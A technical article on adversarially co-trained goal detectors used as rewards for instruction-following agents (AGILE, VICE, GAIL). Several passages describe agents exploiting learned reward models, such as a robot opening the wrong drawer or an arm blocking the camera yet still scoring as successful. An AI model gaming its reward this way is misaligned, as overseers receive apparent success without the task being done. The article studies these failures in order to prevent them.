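# Adversarially co-trained reward models for instruction-conditioned goals

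## How a learned goal detector rewards an agent and how the agent can exploit it

An adversarially co-trained reward model scores whether the state an agent has brought about satisfies an instruction, and the agent receives that score as its reward. The model keeps learning while the agent trains, by distinguishing examples of success from the agent's own attempts. Two 2018 papers set the pattern. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues) introduced AGILE, which uses one reward model for many instructions. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues) introduced VICE, which learns a single goal from examples of the desired outcome. Researchers have since applied the idea to robotics, navigation and language models, and they disagree about how well it serves its main purpose, which is to stop an agent from earning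 reward for things nobody asked for.

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error. Its policy chooses its actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) writes the policy as π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. At each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting somewhat less. The designer therefore has to express everything they want from the agent through the reward.

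### From an instruction to a reward

Bahdanau and colleagues open with the example instruction "build an L-like shape from red blocks", given to an agent that moves coloured blocks around a small grid. The L may lie anywhere on the grid and point in any direction, and irrelevant blue blocks may be scattered around it. A programmed reward has to accept all of these arrangements and reject everything else. It has to do the same for every other instruction the agent might get, so the programmer ends up writing an interpreter for the whole instruction language. Even in a toy world, this requires arbitrary choices. Bahdanau and colleagues, for example, decided that "above" means the cell immediately above, so a block in the top right corner is not "above" one in the bottom left. Ordinary English is so ambiguous that writing an interpreter for it would require solving language understanding first.

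Showing the agent one picture of a finished L does not help much, because many different end states are correct. For a four-block "snake" on a five-by-five grid, Bahdanau and colleagues count 48 placements of the shape, 3 colours for it, 25 positions for the agent, 5,985 ways to place four distracting blocks and 2 colours for those blocks, which gives about 43 million correct end states. The total across the task's nine shapes is 389 million. A reward for resembling one picture would penalise the agent for any block that was not where the picture showed it, even if the shape was correct.

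The same thing happens with physical robots. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) had a robot arm put a book on a shelf with more than one free slot in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*. Their learned classifier accepted any of the slots, and the arm usually used the nearest. With a single goal picture, the arm would have had to use the same slot wherever it started.

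The alternative is to learn the test from many examples. A goal detector is a model D(c, s) that takes an instruction c and a state s and returns a score between 0 and 1 for whether s satisfies c. Training starts from a set of positive examples, each an instruction paired with a state known to satisfy it. The score can be turned into a reward in several ways. AGILE gives a reward of 1 if the score exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, while Singh and colleagues use the logarithm of the score.

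A detector can score a failure as success, which is a false positive, or a success as failure, which is a false negative. *RoboReward* (2026) gives an example of each from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robotics data, which graded robot videos from 1 to 5. The false positive was a 5 for a video that ended with a toy monkey still held above the towel. The false negative was a 2 for a robot that had pulled a drawer open.

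The detector's false positives do more damage than its false negatives. A false negative withholds reward that the agent has earned, which slows learning. A false positive rewards the agent for failing, and because training moves the policy towards whatever earns reward, the agent will keep returning to that state. Singh and colleagues therefore attribute exploitation to false positives.

### Why a fixed detector invites exploitation

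Suppose an engineer trains a goal detector on labelled examples, finds it accurate on held-out examples, and then keeps it fixed while a policy trains on its scores. The policy's attempts vary, and training reinforces those that score higher. Training cannot distinguish attempts that score higher because they are closer to the goal from those that score higher because the detector misjudges them. After many rounds, the policy produces states that were rare or absent in the labelled data, because those states score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that good predictions under the training data's distribution do not guarantee good predictions under the distribution that the optimised policy induces.

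A loophole is a kind of attempt that the detector scores as success even though it does not satisfy the instruction. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, show images of several. They trained reward models on images with known rewards, then trained simulated agents on the models' predictions. A two-legged walker held a walking pose without moving. A robot arm that should have lifted a toy banana dropped it but kept its reward, because its gripper had left the camera's view. Another arm, which was meant to stack two cubes, blocked the camera's view of all the objects.

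The problem persists with larger models. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained only on the scores of a pretrained vision-language model earned increasing predicted reward on a nut-assembly task but never completed it. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that when general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini provide the reward, they fail mainly by rating success as high when true success is low.

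Those failures are easy to spot because true success stays near zero. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) report one that is much harder to notice in *CriticHack*. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained its policy with rewards from Robometer, a fixed detector that scores camera images against an instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but attempts that opened the wrong drawer and failed the task also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When they instead used the simulator's own record of task completion as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. The task, starting policy and optimiser were the same in both cases, so the detector caused the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

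The effect also appeared on a physical arm. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials before training to 24.2% after training with Robometer as the reward, and to 10.0% after training with true completion as the reward. With 120 trials per condition, the gap between the two rewards could be anywhere from about 4 to 25 percentage points, but it is in the same direction as in simulation.

Their explanation rests on a standard result. When training maximises reward r but also penalises the policy for drifting from its starting point π₀, the best policy reweights the original attempts τ exponentially:

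π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Invented scores show the consequence. Let the robot start with 17% successes, 14% wrong-drawer failures and 69% other failures, scored 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, and set β to 0.5. The formula turns these shares into roughly 35%, 23% and 42%. Both successes and wrong-drawer failures have grown, at the expense of the attempts that got nowhere, even though the detector ranks success highest. A loophole need not outscore success in order to spread. It only has to outscore whatever it replaces.

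This also explains why the usual accuracy check did not reveal the problem. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong-drawer failure, it did so only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. These were only about a sixth of all failures, so they barely lowered the average. Luo and colleagues then used their rule to predict which of three arrangements in a cube-stacking task Robometer training would corrupt. In the arrangement they predicted, stacks of the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%, while they did not increase in the other two.

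One remedy is to show the detector more failures before the policy's training starts. Singh and colleagues doubt that this can be enough, since the failures would have to cover the entire state space. But the policy produces failures anyway as it trains, and they are concentrated in states that the current detector wrongly accepts as successes. Co-training updates the detector on these attempts throughout the policy's training.

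### The adversarial game

The procedure comes from image generation. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) trains two networks against each other. A generator produces samples, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample came from the real data rather than the generator. The discriminator learns to classify samples correctly, while the generator learns to make it err. The paper compares the two networks to police and counterfeiters, who each improve in response to the other until the fakes pass for genuine.

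Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, put a policy in the generator's place. Their method, GAIL, starts from recordings of an expert performing a task and repeats a short loop:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Update the discriminator to separate these records from the expert's.
3. Update the policy, by a deliberately limited step, towards behaviour that the discriminator attributes to the expert.

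The loop is meant to produce a policy that visits states and takes actions with the same frequencies as the expert. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, and on most of the harder ones it reached at least 70% of the expert's performance from small sets of recordings. AGILE keeps the loop, adds the instruction as an input and replaces the recordings with finished goal states. Ho and Ermon's discriminator gives high scores to the agent and low scores to the expert. Most later work, including AGILE, reverses this, as do the formulas below.

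What does the discriminator converge to? Fix one instruction. Let p(s) be the frequency of state s among its positive examples and q(s) the frequency of s among the policy's attempts. Given equal numbers of both, the discriminator minimises the cross-entropy loss

L(D) = − Σₛ [ p(s) log D(s) + q(s) log(1 − D(s)) ].

The first term grows when a positive example gets a low score, the second when an attempt gets a high one. If D can take any value at any state, the sum splits into a separate problem for each state. Setting the derivative of −p log D − q log(1 − D) to zero gives p/D = q/(1 − D), hence p(1 − D) = qD, and so

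D*(s) = p(s) / (p(s) + q(s)).

The second derivative, p/D² + q/(1 − D)², is positive, so this is the minimum. The ideal score of a state is therefore the share of positive examples among all copies of that state in the training data. This score doesn't depend on whether s satisfies the instruction. The discriminator estimates where a state came from, so it detects goals only to the extent that a state's origin correlates with success.

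Suppose that a fifth of the attempts end in a loophole, say with the upper drawer open when the instruction named the middle one, and that no positive example for this instruction shows such a state. Then p = 0 and q = 0.2, so the score is 0/(0 + 0.2) = 0 and the agent gets no reward for the loophole. For a fixed detector that never saw the state in training, p = 0 and q = 0, and the formula gives 0/0. The loss doesn't constrain the score there, so the score depends on how the network extrapolates, which can go wrong, as with the walker's frozen pose. Co-training addresses this because a policy that visits a loophole supplies the negative examples that teach the discriminator to reject it. This works only if the discriminator can tell the two drawers apart. If they look alike to the network, it will group the loophole with real successes, and p is no longer zero.

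A real success that the policy seldom reaches might have p = 0.3 and q = 0.1. Its score is then 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, which is above one half, so the reward correctly encourages the policy to reach it more often.

Finally, if the policy matches the examples exactly, so that p = q everywhere, every state scores 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the unique end point of the game under ideal conditions. It works well for image generation, where only the generator is needed after training, but for an agent it makes the reward the same for everything the policy does. Under AGILE's rule, which rewards only scores above 0.5, that reward is zero. A success can even score below 0.5. If 90% of the policy's attempts end in the success from the previous case, its score falls to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9) = 0.25, because the loss counts each of those successes as a failure.

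### Four views

Bahdanau and colleagues and Fu and colleagues train the detector on the agent's attempts because they think these show where the current loopholes are. Xu and Denil also use the attempts, but treat them as an unlabelled mixture of failures and successes rather than as failures. Singh and colleagues have a person check, at intervals, whether the state that the robot's detector scores highest is a success. The remaining approach is to train a detector once on broad data and leave it fixed, as with general-purpose judges like the one in *RoboReward*, or to do without a learned detector.

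## The case for training the detector on the agent's own attempts: AGILE

AGILE stands for Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples. Bahdanau and colleagues designed it for tasks such as folding towels or setting a table, where people can easily recognise the finished result. A detector trained only on pictures of finished results would not learn to reject anything, so it also needs examples of failure. AGILE takes these from the states that the agent passes through while it learns.

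### One round of training

The method needs a fixed set of positive examples and a supply of exercises, each pairing an instruction with a starting state. The positive examples record no actions and do not show how anyone reached the goal, and only the detector trains on them. The policy network shares no parameters with the detector, so it can learn what an instruction means only from the reward.

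In the main experiments sixteen processes ran in parallel, fifteen of them training the policy and one training the detector. Leaving out a filter that the next part describes, a round goes like this:

1. The current policy acts on an instruction, say "put a red circle above a blue square", for 15 steps. The program stores each state along the way, together with the instruction, in a buffer that holds the 100,000 most recent pairs.
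2. The program draws 128 positive examples from the fixed set and 128 attempts from the buffer. It adjusts the detector so that the positive examples score higher and the attempts score lower.
3. The detector scores every new state that the policy reaches. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the score exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise.
4. A3C, a standard algorithm for training policies on several processes at once, adjusts the policy towards actions that brought more reward.

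The detector minimises the cross-entropy loss of the adversarial game, with the instruction c as an extra input, so a positive example adds −log D(c, s) and an attempt adds −log(1 − D(c, s)). A positive example adds 0.22 to the loss if it scores 0.8 and 1.20 if it scores 0.3. An attempt adds 0.22 if it scores 0.2 and 2.30 if it scores 0.9. The attempts that the detector accepts most confidently therefore have the most influence on its next update, which is the correction co-training is meant to provide if those attempts are loopholes.

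The policy maximises

R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · 1{D(c, sₜ) > 0.5} ] + α H(π)

where 1{…} equals 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 when it does not. The discount γ is 0.99. The last term is a small bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied, which helps the agent to explore. Because the sum runs over every step, an agent that reaches an accepted state at step 10 of a 30-step episode and stays there collects 21 rewards, while one that arrives at step 25 collects 6. The agent does best by finishing quickly and then leaving the blocks alone.

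The threshold also means that the agent gains nothing by raising a state's score further above 0.5, so it has no incentive to exploit the detector by looking for odd states with extreme scores. The drawback is that a state scoring 0.49 earns no more than one scoring far lower, so an untrained agent gets no guidance until it reaches a state that scores above 0.5.

Training on the agent's own attempts pushes the detector to depend on the instruction, rather than learn only what finished work generally looks like. Suppose that early in training it accepts any state in which two blocks touch. The policy will then push together whichever blocks are nearest, and the buffer will fill with negative examples such as "put a red circle above a blue square" paired with a picture of a green triangle beside a red square. No positive example for that instruction depends on the triangle touching the square,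 so the detector can lower its loss by using colour, shape and direction to reject such states.

Such mismatches can also come from relabelling. *CounterAlign* (2026) trains robot policies entirely from recordings. It pairs recorded behaviour with a different instruction and trains the discriminator to reject the pair, which is cheaper and safer than letting a robot fail. Relabelling covers cases where the robot does some other recorded task, but it cannot supply failures that appear in no recording, and optimising a policy tends to produce such failures.

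One way to check whether a trained detector uses the instruction is to change one word of it and score the same behaviour again. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) reports this check on a GAIL-style reward model that takes the instruction as an input. In one episode, a simulated agent correctly put a white robot on a bed, and the model gave positive reward at several points, especially when the agent handled the right object. When the researchers changed "white" to "red" and scored the episode again, little reward remained. This is only one episode, but it rules out the simplest failure, a reward that doesn't depend on the colour word at all.

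Once the policy has abandoned a loophole and the last examples of it have left the buffer, nothing in the loss stops the detector from accepting it again. AGILE's buffer holds about 3,300 full episodes, a small fraction of a training run. The later *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains a discriminator with human-written answers as positive examples and a language model's own answers as negatives. To guard against forgetting, it draws half of the negatives from the latest answers and half from a separate reservoir.

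### Dropping the highest-scoring attempts

The loss treats every attempt as a failure, or "assumed non-goal" in the words of Luketina and colleagues, which hurts a competent agent. If the agent reaches the goal at step 10 and stays there, 21 of the 30 states it adds to the negatives are goal states.

Bahdanau and colleagues correct for this with a filter. The program sorts a sample of attempts by the detector's current score, discards the top of the list as probable successes, and uses only the rest as negatives. The share it keeps is the *anticipated negative rate*, ρ. At ρ = 100% there is no filter. At ρ = 25%, the value that worked best in the main experiment, only the lowest-scoring quarter counts as failure. To end up with 128 negatives, the program has to draw 128/0.25 = 512 attempts, score them all and throw away 384. (The paper's pseudocode divides by 1 − ρ instead of ρ, which gives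 the right number only when ρ is 50%. At 25% it would leave about 43 negatives.)

The best value is plausible for a skilled agent in such a small world, even though it looks severe. If the agent typically reaches its goal after seven or eight of its thirty steps, only about a quarter of its states are really failures.

Bahdanau and colleagues found in preliminary runs that the detector could not learn the reward correctly without the filter. They also warn that too small a ρ removes the most informative negatives from the detector's training. A high-scoring attempt may be a real success or a loophole, and the filter discards both because it uses only the score. They recommend tuning ρ for each task, which is easy when a program can check true success, as in their main experiment. But AGILE is meant for tasks where no such program exists, so someone has to choose ρ by inspecting the agent's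 behaviour or reusing a value from elsewhere.

### What changed from GAIL

GAIL's aim of matching the expert's frequencies does not carry over to AGILE. Ho and Ermon prove that GAIL's objective measures the distance between the policy's frequencies and the expert's. An AGILE agent could not match the frequencies in its examples, because they contain only finished states and the agent has to pass through unfinished states to reach them. Matching them would also be undesirable. If a red circle can go above a blue square in twenty places, an agent that always picks the nearest has followed the instruction, even if the examples are spread evenly over all twenty.

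AGILE also requires less skill from the people who supply examples. Its detector classifies states rather than actions, so someone who cannot operate the robot can still supply photographs of a laid table.

The reward rule also differs. An earlier version of the paper compared AGILE's thresholded reward with a "GAIL-style" reward of log D and argued that the threshold was preferable. In the final version, Bahdanau and colleagues explain that log D was the wrong comparison. GAIL's scores run the opposite way, so its score is 1 − D in AGILE's notation, and GAIL treats the logarithm of that score as a cost to minimise. Negating this cost gives the equivalent reward, −log(1 − D). The researchers never ran AGILE with this reward, though they expect that it would work.

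*TAD* (2026), a method for training a robot policy from a teacher policy's recordings, uses a third rule. Its loss is essentially the same as AGILE's, and it also replays recent attempts, but its reward is log D − log(1 − D). The table shows the reward each rule gives for the same score.

| Score D | AGILE | GAIL, in AGILE's notation | *TAD* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
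| 0.51 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 2.30 | 2.20 |

Under either of the logarithmic rules, an agent earns much more by raising its score from 0.51 to 0.90, so it still has an incentive to pursue whatever the discriminator scores highest. AGILE gives both scores the same reward. But the logarithmic rules also reward progress below the threshold, where AGILE gives no reward. *TAD* states plainly that such a reward measures likeness to the teacher, as the discriminator has learned it, and not success at the task. The same caution applies to AGILE's reward.

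### Results on instructions that a program could check

The main experiment used GridLU, a five-by-five grid named after SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's early language-understanding program. The grid holds blocks in three shapes and three colours. The agent can step in four directions, pick up a block, put it down, or wait. Both networks receive the grid as a small colour image.

The first task, GridLU-Relations, has 990 instructions. Of these, 150 tell the agent where to stand relative to a block, and 840 tell it to put one block in some relation to another. An instruction may identify a block by colour, shape or both. Training lasted 500 million steps, or about 17 million episodes, and the task has at least 17 million distinct starting situations, so the agent could hardly have succeeded by memorising them.

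Bahdanau and colleagues wrote a program that checks exactly whether a state satisfies an instruction. They used it to measure success, counting an episode as successful if its last state satisfied the instruction, and to provide the true reward for training two comparison agents. AGILE never received the program's output. One comparison agent used plain A3C. The other added *reward prediction*, in which the agent replays past moments and predicts whether a reward followed. This helps it connect instructions with outcomes.

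AGILE reached 99.5% success, averaged over five runs. It learned the task more easily than plain A3C did, even though A3C had the true reward. The agent with reward prediction did slightly better, at 99.9%, failing in one episode in a thousand compared with AGILE's one in two hundred. AGILE's result is still strong, given that it had to work out the meaning of 990 instructions from examples.

However, the instructions were expressions in a formal language, and the structure of each instruction determined how the modules in both the detector and the policy were connected. For "a red circle north of a blue square", a "circle" module feeds a "red" module, a "square" module feeds a "blue" module, and both branches feed a "north" module. The grammar is therefore built in, and the networks have to learn only what the twelve words mean. Bahdanau and colleagues repeated the experiment with a network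 that reads the instruction as a plain sequence of symbols. Success fell only to 97.5%, and the agent learned almost as fast as one that had the same network but used the true reward and reward prediction. So the method does not depend on a built-in grammar, although the instructions still came from a generator rather than from people.

They also tested whether the agent had learned the language or only a list of commands. They withheld a tenth of the instructions from both the exercises and the positive examples, and the agent succeeded as often on these as on the rest. The test is easier than it sounds, because most instructions have an equivalent: putting a circle north of a square is the same as putting a square south of a circle. If the withheld tenth was chosen at random, the training set contained the equivalents of about nine in ten of them. The agent still had to interpret a sentence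 it had never seen, but it had usually practised the task described.

AGILE's success depends heavily on the number of positive examples. With 8,000, about eight per instruction, it succeeded in more than half of its episodes. Its best result took about 130,000, or roughly 130 per instruction. These success rates are somewhat generous, because each is the highest the agents reached at any point in training, and someone without a checker would not know when to stop. A generator can produce 130,000 goal states in moments, but having people photograph or label them would be expensive, and the cost would grow with the number of instructions.

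### The detector's errors during training

Unlike most tasks, GridLU-Relations provides a record of how the detector's mistakes changed as the policy trained against it, because the checker could also grade the detector.

Over the first 20 million steps, the detector's false positive rate was between 20% and 50%, depending on ρ. Its false negative rate stayed below 3% throughout training. With ρ at 25%, the false positive rate then fell, and the detector's accuracy peaked at 99.5%. The policy could have settled into one of the early loopholes, since the detector rewarded them, but it ultimately did not. This is the best evidence in the paper that co-training closes loopholes.

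Agents trained with a weaker filter (larger values of ρ) learned faster at first, and an engineer who watched only the first 100 million steps would have preferred those settings. But after 100 to 200 million steps their success rate began to fall, and the detector's accuracy fell with it as false positives multiplied. With more of the agent's successes mislabelled as failures, the detector began to reward failures that it had previously rejected. Continued training on the agent's attempts therefore did not reliably remove loopholes.

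Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the detector's early leniency helps the agent learn. When the reward is strict from the start, an untrained agent may wander for a long time before it completes an instruction by accident, and until then it has nothing to learn from. A lenient detector rewards rough approximations and becomes stricter as the policy improves, which acts as a curriculum. That would explain how AGILE could learn more easily than A3C with a perfect reward.

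The curriculum idea fits the curves and is consistent with the finding that false positives do the most damage under a fixed detector. An early false positive in AGILE is temporary, whereas a fixed detector would keep rewarding the same mistake. But the curriculum remains a hypothesis. One could test it by giving A3C the true reward plus false positives at the same declining rate, either at random or only for near misses, but the paper does not include this experiment. The kind of false positive also matters, because the agent learns something useful from a reward for placing a circle one cell away from its target, but not from a reward for placing it in the far corner.

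### Reusing a frozen detector

Bahdanau and colleagues reasoned that knowledge of what an instruction requires should survive a change in the environment better than the policy's knowledge of how to achieve it. To test this, they trained AGILE as usual and then made all red squares immovable. Almost every instruction could still be carried out, but to get a red square next to another block, the agent now had to move the other block.

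Success on instructions that mention a red square dropped from 98% to 52%. After the detector was frozen, the policy continued to train on its scores, and success recovered to 69.3%, making up a little over a third of the loss.

The recovery shows that the detector had learned something about goals that did not depend on the old way of reaching them. It does not explain the remaining loss. The policy may have needed more practice, the few impossible cases may account for part of the loss, or the frozen detector may have wrongly accepted some states. Fine-tuning a second policy on the true reward under the same conditions would have separated the policy's difficulties from the detector's errors.

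This is also the only experiment in the paper where a policy trains against a detector that no longer changes. Unlike an ordinary fixed detector, the frozen detector had already learned from a long succession of attempts during co-training. The experiment therefore suggests that co-training can produce a detector good enough to reuse for a while, but it doesn't show that an ordinary fixed detector would have failed.

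To support the second claim, Bahdanau and colleagues would have needed to compare AGILE with a policy trained on a fixed detector. They could have trained a detector from scratch on the same positive examples, with negative examples from random play or from goal states paired with the wrong instruction, then frozen it and trained a new policy on its scores for the full 500 million steps. Instead, they compared AGILE on GridLU-Relations only with agents that had the true reward, so the experiments show that co-training works but not whether it works better than keeping the detector fixed.

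It is unclear how the missing experiment would have turned out. The early false-positive rates suggest that a detector trained only on clumsy attempts, which are all that random play would supply, leaves the agent many errors to exploit. But those rates come from a network that had barely begun to learn. GridLU is also tiny, its images are free of noise, and its instructions use only five relations. With 130,000 goal states and unlimited mismatched pairs, an engineer might well produce a fixed detector with hardly any loopholes. Co-training should help most where nobody can list the possible failures in advance, so a five-by-five grid is a weak test of its advantage.

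### Arrangements judged by people

The second task, GridLU-Arrangements, is closer to the situation that motivated AGILE. It uses the nine block shapes, such as the four-block snake. Each instruction names a shape and may also name one of three colours, which gives 36 instructions. A generator supplied 100,000 positive examples, about 0.03% of the 389 million correct end states. This time Bahdanau and colleagues deliberately wrote no checker and had people judge the results.

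Half of the episodes began with four blocks of a single colour. The other half began with eight, four in the colour that the instruction named and four in another colour that were in the way. After 100 million steps of training, people looked at the final state of 200 test episodes and found the right shape in 58% of them. The agent succeeded in 92% of the episodes with four blocks but only 24% of those with eight.

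The result with four blocks is impressive for an agent that learned shapes such as "snake" from a small fraction of the possibilities and with no programmed reward. On eight blocks, Bahdanau and colleagues report that the agent tended towards the correct arrangement, but blocks of the other colour obstructed it and it could not recover. This would mean that the detector was correct and the policy lacked the skill to complete the shape, which is plausible because eight blocks on twenty-five cells leave little room to manoeuvre. The paper gives only human verdicts on the final states, and comparing them with the detector's scores would test this explanation. The policy was at fault if the detector rejected the failed shapes, but it had exploited errors in the detector if they were accepted.

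The comparison matters more because of how the researchers chose the agent for this test. They trained policies and detectors from ten random starting points, saved copies during training, and kept the pair whose policy earned the most reward from its own detector. Without a checker, they had little else to go by. But each of the ten policies had a different detector, so choosing the highest reward favours lenient detectors as well as skilled policies. The published success rates avoid this problem because they rest on human judgement at the end, but that judgement came too late to influence which agent they picked.

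The positive examples were also unusually well matched to the agent's experience. The generator drew them from the same distribution as the episodes, with the same rendering, the same blocks and the agent itself in view, so the detector had few ways to tell examples from attempts except by the arrangement of the blocks. Photographs from a real kitchen would not match the agent's experience so closely. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that an expert's pictures may be taken from a different viewpoint, and that the agent's body may appear in its own pictures but not in the expert's. Either difference would let a detector reject every attempt, including the successful ones, regardless of how the objects are arranged. They suggest adapting methods for imitation from a third-person view, but did not test any.

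## The case from probabilistic inference: VICE

Bahdanau and colleagues defend AGILE's threshold and filter mainly by showing that they work. Fu, Singh and colleagues derived a similar procedure from probability theory. In variational inverse control with events (VICE), a goal is an event that may happen at any step, such as a mug standing on a coaster, and the agent should act to make that event probable. As in AGILE, people supply examples of the outcome but don't have to show how to reach it.

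The obvious way to use such examples is to train a classifier that separates desired from undesired states. Fu, Singh and colleagues argue that this approach provides no rule for choosing the undesired states and no reason to expect that an agent rewarded by the classifier will do what the user wanted. VICE derives both the reward and the source of the negative examples from one probability model.

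### Reward as the log-probability of an event

The model comes from control as inference, which treats choosing actions as a problem of working out probabilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the usual construction, which gives every time step a binary "optimality" variable that is more likely to equal 1 when the reward is higher. It then infers which actions are likely given that the variable equals 1 at every step. The designer still has to write the reward, because optimality is defined by it.

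VICE puts something observable in its place. The variable eₜ equals 1 if the event happens at step t, and the reward follows from its probability:

r(s, a) = log p(e = 1 | s, a)

The reward is 0 in a state where the event is certain, −0.69 where its probability is 0.5, and −4.61 where its probability is 0.01. The logarithm turns a product of probabilities over several steps into a sum of rewards, which reinforcement learning algorithms maximise.

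*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) connects this kind of inference to maximum entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives its usual reward plus a bonus for varying its actions. The two are equivalent if each action has only one possible outcome. If outcomes are random, exact inference produces risk-seeking policies, because assuming success makes lucky outcomes seem more likely than they are. Variational inference avoids this by keeping the outcome probabilities fixed and adjusting only the policy.

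That correction has a drawback when the probabilities describe a real event, because raising the event's expected log-probability is close to, but not the same as, raising its probability. Suppose one action leads, with equal chance, to a state where the event has probability 0.9 or to one where it has probability 0.001. Another action always leads to a probability of 0.3. The first action produces the event about 45% of the time, but its average log-probability is −3.51, compared with −1.20 for the second. Leaving the entropy bonus aside, an agent that maximises expected reward will therefore choose the second action and succeed only 30% of the time.

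### Three ways to ask for an event

Fu, Singh and colleagues distinguish three queries by when the event must happen. For ALL, it must happen at every step, as when a robot has to keep a pole upright. For AT, it must happen at one given step. For ANY, it must happen at least once, as when a robot has to press a switch.

Write pₜ for the probability of the event at step t, given the state and action. Let Q be the value of taking an action and V the value of the state that follows. If each action has one outcome, the updates are

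ALL: Q(sₜ, aₜ) = log pₜ + V(sₜ₊₁)

ANY: Q(sₜ, aₜ) = log [ pₜ + (1 − pₜ) · exp V(sₜ₊₁) ]

The ALL update is the ordinary reinforcement learning rule, which adds the current reward to the value at the next step. In the ANY update, the event either happens now, with probability pₜ, or doesn't happen now but may happen later. V is a soft maximum over the values of the available actions. An AT query is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of log p at the chosen step and zero at all others.

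The queries can give different results, as in a hypothetical three-step task where a robot arm should bring a ball onto a target. The arm can push the ball gently, keeping it near the target throughout, or throw it, so that it passes over the target at the second step and then moves away.

| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Event at every step (ALL) | Event at least once (ANY) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
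| Push | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Throw | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.955 |

For ALL, the probabilities multiply, and the throw's two low values make its product smaller than the push's, so the agent should push. For ANY, the update works backwards from the last step. The throw's chance is 0.05 at step 3, 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.9525 from step 2 onwards, and 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9525 ≈ 0.955 from step 1 onwards. The push's chance goes from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875, so the agent should throw. For AT, the choice depends on the step in the query, since the throw is better at step 2 and the push at step 3.

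The ANY formula treats the event at each step as an independent draw, which creates a loophole when the probabilities come from a learned detector. If an agent stands still for thirty steps in a state scored 0.1, the formula puts its chance of achieving the event at 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. But if the score reflects the detector's uncertainty about whether the image shows success, the event occurs at all thirty steps or at none of them, and the chance is still 10%. Co-training limits the problem because an agent that waits in that state supplies many negative examples of it.

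A later paper, *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference* (Rudner, Pong and colleagues, 2021), handles the open arrival time differently, by inferring a probability distribution over when the agent reaches a given goal state along with the policy. The reward depends on the log-probability that the next move leads into the goal, which the agent estimates from its own experience of how actions change the world. The method needs no detector, so the agent has none to exploit. However, the user has to name one exact goal state, so the method can't accept many different arrangements as success, as a detector can.

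### Learning the event's probability from successes alone

So far the event's probability has been given. In practice the user has only a set of example success states, so VICE estimates the probability from them by maximum likelihood, choosing the model under which the examples are most probable.

Let p₀(s) be how often state s occurs before anyone asks for the event. By Bayes' rule, a model with parameters θ predicts that success states occur with frequency

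p_θ(s | e = 1) = p_θ(e = 1 | s) · p₀(s) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of p_θ(e = 1 | s) · p₀(s) over all states and makes the frequencies add up to one. Without Z, the model could fit the examples perfectly by giving every state a probability of 1. Differentiating the average log-likelihood gives

E_examples[ ∇ log p_θ(e = 1 | s) ] − E_model[ ∇ log p_θ(e = 1 | s) ]

The first term raises the event's probability at the examples, and the second, which comes from Z, lowers it at the states where success is likely under the current model. Those states can't all be listed in a large world, but training a policy to maximize the current log-probabilities steers it toward them, so the states it visits in its attempts can be used instead.

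This is why Fu, Singh and colleagues argue that VICE determines where negatives should come from. The second term in the likelihood calculation already specifies their distribution, which the current policy approximates, whereas a classifier's designer has to pick a set of failures and hope it is adequate.

For example, suppose a real success, a loophole and an obvious failure are equally common end states, and the model gives them event probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. Dividing each by their sum gives the model's predicted distribution of successes, which is 47%, 47% and 6%. All the user's examples show the real success. If each log-probability is a separate parameter, the gradient raises the real success's log-probability by 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 and lowers the loophole's by 0.47 and the obvious failure's by 0.06. It therefore corrects the loophole eight times as much as the obvious failure.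 Negatives drawn at random would correct both equally, and in a world with millions of states they might never include the loophole.

The attempts also play a different role in this calculation than in AGILE. AGILE's loss counts every attempt as a failure, so Bahdanau and colleagues have to filter out probable successes. In the likelihood calculation, an attempt is a sample used to estimate Z. If the policy reaches a success state exactly as often as that state occurs among the examples, the two terms cancel and the state's probability doesn't change. The terms don't cancel if the policy always picks the easiest of several correct outcomes, so keeping successes among VICE's negatives is justified only to the extent that the policy matches the examples.

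### A discriminator that contains the policy

VICE trains a discriminator of a special form instead of computing this gradient directly. The form comes from research on inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) starts from the ideal score p/(p + q), where p is the frequency among examples and q is the frequency among attempts. An ordinary discriminator learns this whole ratio. But q can be computed from the probabilities the policy assigns to its own actions, so the network only has to learn p. The paper proves that training such a discriminator is equivalent to maximum likelihood.

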